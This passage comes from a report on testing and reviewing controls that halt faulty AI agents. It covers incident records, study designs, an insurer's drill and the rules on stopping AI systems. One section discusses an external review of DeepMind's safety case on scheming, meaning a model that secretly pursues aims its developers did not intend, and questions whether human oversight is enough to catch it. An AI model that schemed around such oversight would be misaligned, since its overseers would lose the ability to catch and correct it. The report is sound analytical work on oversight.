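Trout and colleagues want insurers to base premiums on the safeguards in place, as well as on performance tests and red teaming. These are mostly proposals. They also cite two surveys that suggest underwriters accept assurances too readily. In one, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so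 the gap is weak evidence at best.

A discount for a control reflects an underwriter's opinion of its effect and should not count as evidence that it works. But insurers could help to produce that evidence. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled data from malpractice claims and used them to improve practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents and to encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. If those reports included the time of each step from the first wrong action to the halt, they would provide information that almost no public source has.

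### The records a real test needs

Anyone who wants to measure what a control saves needs records of uneventful days as well as disasters.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Near misses, meaning failures that a control blocked | A control that works every time leaves no trace |
| The level of automation and the controls in force at the time | Nobody can compare incidents with and without a control |
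| The times of the first wrong action, the alarm, the decision and the halt | Nobody can tell whether a stop shortened the incident |
| The number of deployments and actions, including those without trouble | A rise in incidents may only reflect wider use |
| The loss at the halt and the loss after recovery | A good stop and a lucky recovery look the same |

The number of deployments matters because a count of reported incidents depends on how widely people use the system, as well as how often each use does harm and how readily people report it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates these three factors. If reported incidents double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, assuming people report harm as readily as before.

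A single database entry can cover one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, because three of the 2025 entries summarised many cases. They add that most AI deployments were outside any incident reporting scheme as of May 2026.

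Srivastava and Sah estimate that a study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in the probability of harm. They want experts to code the level of automation with a kappa above 0.75, well above what the two language models achieved in Perez's study. The models' ratings agreed less on autonomy than on what had stopped the system.

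Estimating the effect on severity would probably take more data, because a few huge losses dominate the average. In the earlier example, an organisation's incidents cost $20,000 nine times in ten and $820,000 otherwise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a control that halves every loss, a study would need about 230 incidents with the control and 230 without. A retailer with one runaway fault every two years would need about 900 years to collect that many. It has to pool its records with other firms, or measure something that varies less than financial loss, such as the time taken to halt a fault.

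### Designs that could show cause

Even with good records, the effect of controls would be hard to isolate because careful firms buy more of them. If these firms also have smaller losses, the reason may be the controls or the firms' carefulness. Srivastava and Sah propose three study designs to separate the two. Their designs are meant to test whether automation raises the chance of harm, but a study of containment could use them with loss per incident, or time to halt, as the outcome.

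The easiest method to picture is regression discontinuity, which relies on a threshold. Suppose a person must approve every refund above $500. Refunds of $490 and $510 are otherwise similar, so a sudden change at $500 in the share of wrong refunds that go through probably comes from the approval step. If 90% go through just below the threshold and 40% just above it, the reviewers stop more than half of the wrong refunds that would otherwise go through. The result applies only to refunds of around $500, and it is unreliable if customers or the agent have learned to stay just under the limit. Srivastava and Sah also suggest using the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act. Those fit less well because the Act sorts systems largely by their use and has no score that would place similar systems just above and just below a cutoff.

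Another design, difference-in-differences, uses rules that begin at different times in different places. For example, one country might require a tested stop from January while its neighbour does not. Suppose that over the following year, the average loss per incident falls from $100,000 to $60,000 in the first country and from $90,000 to $80,000 in the second. Subtracting the neighbour's $10,000 fall, which is used to estimate the effect of everything else that changed, from the first country's $40,000 fall gives an estimated effect of $30,000 per incident for the rule. This estimate is valid only if average losses in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the rule. That may not be true if a country passes the law just after a scandal, because its losses might have fallen anyway.

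The remaining design uses what economists call an instrumental variable, an outside event that affects harm only by changing how much firms automate. Srivastava and Sah suggest using the arrival of a cloud AI service in a country. Researchers would predict each firm's automation from the service's availability, then test whether higher predicted automation is associated with more harm. The main weakness is that the service may also affect harm in other ways. For example, it may bring better models, which fail less often, and the study would then make automation look safer than it is.

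Researchers can also report how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain their result, and Srivastava and Sah recommend using the E-value for this. If harm is three times as common without a control, the E-value is about 5.4. A hidden factor, such as a firm's general carefulness, would then have to be associated with both the control and the harm by a risk ratio of at least 5.4 each to account for the whole difference.

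A large organisation can estimate the effect of automatic stops without waiting for a change in the law. If it plans to connect them to forty similar agents over several months, it can choose the order at random. Until the last agent is connected, it can compare how long faults run in agents with and without stops, since the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Agents that could do serious damage should get their stops first and be left out of the comparison.

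Real faults may still be too rare to give a result within those months. The organisation can plant the same fault in a test copy, run it twenty times with the stop connected and twenty times without, and compare the losses. Everything else is identical, so any difference in losses comes from the stop. This drill does not measure how often such faults occur, and staff who expect it may respond faster than they would to a real fault at three in the morning. Unannounced drills at odd hours would give a more accurate figure for any control that depends on people.

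## Carrying out the governance review

A governance review should establish whether an organisation's controls would keep the loss from a single incident below the largest loss the organisation can tolerate. The reviewers set the scope, get that limit in writing and identify the controls meant to keep losses below it. They then test those controls, score the loss that remains and report it.

An insurer's AI agent, for example, approves and pays claims. If it develops a fault, it can lose the company $10,000 a minute. Company policy requires staff to halt a faulty agent within five minutes, which would limit the loss to $50,000.

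### Setting the scope and the tolerable loss

The review should trace each payment from the agent's decision to the bank and record who can interrupt it at each point. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. The insurer probably controls only the interface to its own payment system and perhaps the server running the agent's program. If its policy relies on the supplier to switch off the model, the review should also cover the supplier. Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. The insurer can ask its own supplier for the same information.

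The board should set the tolerable loss before it sees any test results, because it may otherwise be tempted to choose a figure just above them. The insurer's board sets the limit at $100,000 per incident, before any recovery.

Some harms need a limit measured in something other than money. An agent that wrongly refuses claims saves the insurer money at first, so a limit on the insurer's losses alone would not reveal the problem until customers complained or sued. The board therefore adds a second limit of 200 customers wrongly refused.

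### Checking the design first

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A control is well designed if it would keep the loss below the tolerance when everything works as described. It operates effectively if it consistently works that way in practice.

The five-minute halt is well designed because $50,000 is within the tolerance. Citigroup's limit on single orders worked as intended but was poorly designed, because it could not limit the total value of a basket.

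Checking the design should come first because it usually takes only a list of scenarios and some arithmetic. Knight Capital neglected this step. The SEC found that, in its assessment, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended. It had not concentrated on risks such as a malfunction in the order router, which nearly ruined the firm.

The insurer's reviewers should therefore start with what could go wrong and ask which control would limit each loss. Besides a runaway fault, the agent could make a small, steady error, such as overpaying each of its 400 daily claims by $20. That would cost $8,000 a day, and an alarm for unusual payments would probably not detect it. If the finance team found the error after 30 days, the insurer would have lost $240,000. The five-minute halt would not limit this loss, because nobody would know about the error until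 then. Checking a sample of payments against the policy terms every week could limit the loss to $56,000, provided the sample is large enough to reveal the error.

### Ranking the evidence

Reviewers can usually find four kinds of evidence about a control. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | What the organisation intends | Nobody may have built the control or tried to use it |
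| Configuration | That a limit exists, and its present setting | Someone may have changed it last month, or it may not be connected to anything that can stop the system |
| Logs | How the control performed in real use | They cover only the faults that have already happened |
| Live drill | Whether the control works against a chosen fault, and how fast | Staff may expect it, or the fault may be easier to spot than a real one |

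The order is only a guide. Records of a real incident are better evidence than a drill that everyone knew about in advance. To check a hard limit, the configuration and one oversized test payment may be enough. A halt that depends on people needs a drill, because no document shows how long it takes to find the person with the authority to order it.

*AI incident response plans*, a checklist from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, includes two useful questions to ask staff. One is whether anyone has tested or practised the policies, and the other is who can decide to pause or stop operations. If two managers answer the second question with different names, the reviewers have found a problem before the drill begins.

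Good logs make the review much easier. Kasneci and Kasneci want the record of each action to include the evidence the system used and the rule that authorised the action. With such records, the insurer's reviewers could pick out every payment made under an exception. They also need logs that cover the whole period under review. The EU's AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an annual review of a company that keeps only the minimum would have no logs for half the year.

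### Running the drill

The insurer's reviewers prepare false claims that resemble the results of a real fault and can be paid only to accounts the company owns. They release the claims at seven on a Tuesday evening and tell nobody in the claims department except its deputy head, who can call off the drill. They start timing at the first wrong payment.

The alarm reaches the duty manager after 18 minutes. The manager then spends 12 minutes trying to reach the head of claims, the only person allowed to halt the agent. Disconnecting the agent takes another 5 minutes. Over the full 35 minutes, a real fault would have cost $350,000, seven times the figure implied by the policy, which included only the time for disconnection.

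To stay within $100,000, the insurer must halt the agent within 10 minutes or, if the halt still takes 35 minutes, cap payments at just under $2,860 a minute. It can also combine a faster halt with a cap.

| Change | Time to halt | Most it can lose per minute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 minutes | $10,000 | $350,000 |
| Duty manager may halt the agent alone, and decides in 2 minutes | 25 minutes | $10,000 | $250,000 |
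| The same, with an alarm after 3 minutes | 10 minutes | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Rate cap only | 35 minutes | $2,857 | $100,000 |
| Duty manager may halt the agent alone, with the rate cap | 25 minutes | $2,857 | about $71,000 |

The insurer will need some margin, and only the last option leaves any. If $20,000 of payments are already on their way when the agent stops, the agent has to be halted within 8 minutes, or the cap has to fall to about $2,290 a minute.

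A per-minute cap would also block a valid claim for $8,000. The insurer could instead allow $100,000 in any 35 minutes, which would permit large single claims. On a normal day the insurer pays out $1 million over eight working hours, or about $73,000 every 35 minutes, so this cap would rarely delay anyone except after a storm.

However, this kind of cap protects the insurer only if the halt works. If staff take 70 minutes to halt the agent, it can lose $200,000. A cap of $100,000 a day would not depend on the halt, but it would block nine-tenths of the insurer's normal payments.

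After the halt, the reviewers should try to make a payment with the agent's credential to confirm that the agent has really stopped. They should also repeat the drill when the usual duty manager is on holiday.

Staff who halt the agent in time in all ten drills might still be too slow in about a quarter of real incidents. To be reasonably confident that they would miss the deadline less than one time in ten, the insurer would need 29 successful drills in a row. A company is unlikely to run that many surprise drills, but it can test an automatic stop against hundreds of simulated faults overnight. That is a good reason to use an automatic stop for the scenarios with the largest losses, although the simulated faults have to vary because repeating the same one adds little evidence.

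### Scoring and reporting what remains

The reviewers should score each scenario by the loss that remains with the controls as tested, in the same unit as the tolerance.

| Scenario | Tolerance | Loss according to policy | Loss on the evidence | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway payments | $100,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 | Drill |
| Small, steady overpayments | $100,000 | Not covered | $240,000 | Calculation from the dates of the monthly accounts |
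| Wrongful refusals | 200 customers | Not covered | Unknown | None |

If no one has tested a control, the report should list it as unknown, and the board should assume that it does not work. Reviewers sometimes mistakenly mark such a control as satisfactory because nothing has gone wrong yet. If the organisation has the data to estimate how often each fault is likely to occur, the estimate belongs in a separate column.

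The report to the board can then open with the main finding, that one fault in the claims agent could cost $350,000 when the limit is $100,000. It should say who will fix the problem and by what date, and recommend a restriction until then, such as the rate cap. The board can also withdraw the agent or accept a higher limit. If it raises the limit, it should record the new figure and the reason, so that nobody later mistakes the decision for an oversight.

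### How reviews go wrong

Many reviews end with a single score for the whole system, which can hide the losses that containment is meant to limit. Suppose one agent makes 50 mistakes a year that cost $1,000 each, and another has a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs $5 million. Both have an expected loss of $50,000 a year. If the organisation tolerates losses of up to $100,000 per incident, each of the first agent's mistakes is well within the limit, but the second agent's fault would cost 50 times that amount. Averaging the results for separate controls can also hide a serious weakness. If nine of the insurer's ten controls pass and the halt fails, the system scores 90%, even though the halt may be the only control that limits a runaway fault.

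Reviewers can also overestimate protection by treating controls that share a weakness as independent. Suppose the insurer's alarm and its human reviewers each miss 10% of runaway faults. If they fail independently, only 1% of these faults will get past both. But if half of each one's misses come from errors in the claims database they both use, just over 5% will. The review team can go through the list of shared components, such as a database, a login or a manager, and recalculate the loss with each one out of action. The rate cap in the example needs the same check. Its $100,000 figure already assumes a halt after 35 minutes, so it would be misleading to present the cap and the halt to the board as two separate safeguards.

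Another common mistake is to treat a named reviewer as proof of oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person can stop anything. Better evidence would be the reviewer's catch rate in a test with planted errors, the last time they stopped something, and what happened to them afterwards.

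### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. According to DeepMind, tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

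Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument, particularly its reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need the same skill to do such harm. DeepMind said that threat modelling and examples supported this premise, but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph of assertion.

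They answered with the counterexamples of Knight Capital's failure in 2012 and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In both cases, the damage came from access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary checks, and nobody had to deceive a supervisor.

The reviewers also argued more fully against relying on oversight. They said that DeepMind had not specified what the oversight consisted of in practice, and that the comparison with employees was weak because AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time, and can produce more than people can realistically review. They also cited the familiar weaknesses of human review, such as fatigue and automation bias.

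This is a strong challenge to the premise, but the counterexamples are weaker than they seem. DeepMind's case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight's loss of about $460 million is well below that threshold, while CrowdStrike's update exceeded it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both events were also accidents. They show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change, which matters a great deal for containment, but they do not show that a model could carry out a long deception unnoticed.

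The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, though they acknowledged that DeepMind might have meant it only as research. They had little contact with DeepMind, so the company may have done some of the analysis they found missing. An insurer's reviewers should therefore ask at the start which decision a document is meant to support, and should have enough access to request what it leaves out.

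Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment, so that it does not influence their own. The insurer's team could estimate the worst loss the agent could cause before opening the company's own risk assessment. The recommendation to establish how long a safety case stays valid is just as useful for a governance review. For example, a drill result for the claims agent should lapse when the insurer changes the model, raises a payment limit or connects a new tool.

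The DeepMind review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. A company with sixty agents cannot do that for each one. It can start with a quick calculation of the loss each agent could cause without any controls, and reserve the full review for agents whose losses could exceed the tolerance.

### What the rules require

Few rules require an organisation to take all these steps. The table compares six rules as of December 2026. The US and EU trading rules cover automated trading whether or not the software uses AI.

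| Rule | Status | Limit or stop | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but applies to high-risk systems only from December 2027 or August 2028 | People can override outputs and stop the system; users of the system suspend it if they have reason to see a risk | Neither article requires a timed drill |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Manage 2.4 | Voluntary US framework from 2023 | Mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate the system | No set test |
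| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding on US brokers with direct access to markets | Automatic checks before each order, including limits on order size and on total credit or capital | Review at least once a year, with certification by the chief executive |
| RTS 6, the EU standard for algorithmic trading | Binding on investment firms that trade by algorithm | A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders | Annual self-assessment, and stress tests at twice the recent peak volume |
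| UK impact tolerances | Binding on banks, insurers and some other financial firms | Each important service stays within a maximum tolerable disruption | Tests against severe but plausible scenarios |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Guidance from January 2026 | Limits on each agent's autonomy and tools; human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Regular audits of human oversight |

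The trading rules are the most specific. Rule 15c3-5 requires controls that act before an order reaches the market, and Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC charged under it. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. It also requires that compliance staff either have access to the kill function or can at all times contact someone who does. The same arrangement would have saved the insurer's duty manager most of those 12 minutes. The kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so it would not have removed the positions Knight already held.

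The UK's impact tolerances come closest to the procedure for the claims agent, because the firm has to set a limit and then test whether it can stay within it. Firms have had to meet the full requirements since 31 March 2025. But the tolerance limits disruption to a service, usually measured in time, and an agent that pays the wrong people on time may not disrupt the service, whereas halting the agent does. A UK insurer therefore has to satisfy two limits, by stopping a faulty agent quickly and paying genuine claims some other way before the disruption exceeds the tolerance.

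The AI Act is much less exact. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies a high-risk system must ensure that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Under the Commission's *Article 26* page, companies that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A named reviewer without authority would not satisfy this requirement, but the article does not specify how a company should prove that its reviewer has that authority.

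These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Council of the EU documents (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

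Even then, the duties will not apply to some systems. Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The duties may not apply to the claims agent at all, because the only insurance uses on the high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. IAPP mentions the routing of insurance claims as a use that needs proper legal analysis, so the insurer should record the reasons for its classification. The classification would not change the $350,000 cost of a runaway fault.

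Singapore's framework is voluntary but deals directly with agents. *Singapore's Framework For Agentic AI Systems* (Kok, 2026) gives the example of making an agent follow a set procedure instead of letting it define every step. IMDA, the government agency behind the framework, treats regular audits of human oversight as a response to automation bias, so it does not assume that an approval step will keep working once it is in place. The government said in October 2026 that existing guidelines already apply to agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards, according to Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). A week later, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* reports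 that it also published a four-step guide to testing agents. Accredited testers could help companies that have nobody independent enough to run a drill.

### Seven binding stop requirements out of forty

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and companies' own frameworks, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. An instrument counted if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required the system to include the ability to halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

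Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. In California, for instance, a company that licenses out an AI system must revoke the licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for other customers.

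The count depends partly on what Perez included. Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem and contain no stop requirement. Counting them as one instrument would raise the share with a stop requirement from 18% to 25%. Perez also left out rules for existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. That would exclude trading rules like RTS 6, so the figure may understate a financial firm's duties to stop its systems.

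Even the binding provisions leave three points undecided. The AI Act does not define a safe state, and the company using the system judges whether a risk is serious enough to suspend the system. Perez also points out that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The insurer can settle these points in its own policy. For the claims agent, a safe state could mean that no payment leaves the company and every unfinished claim goes to a person. The trigger could be an unusual rate of payments, as for the retailer's agent, and the halt would count as complete only after a test payment had been refused, as in the drill.
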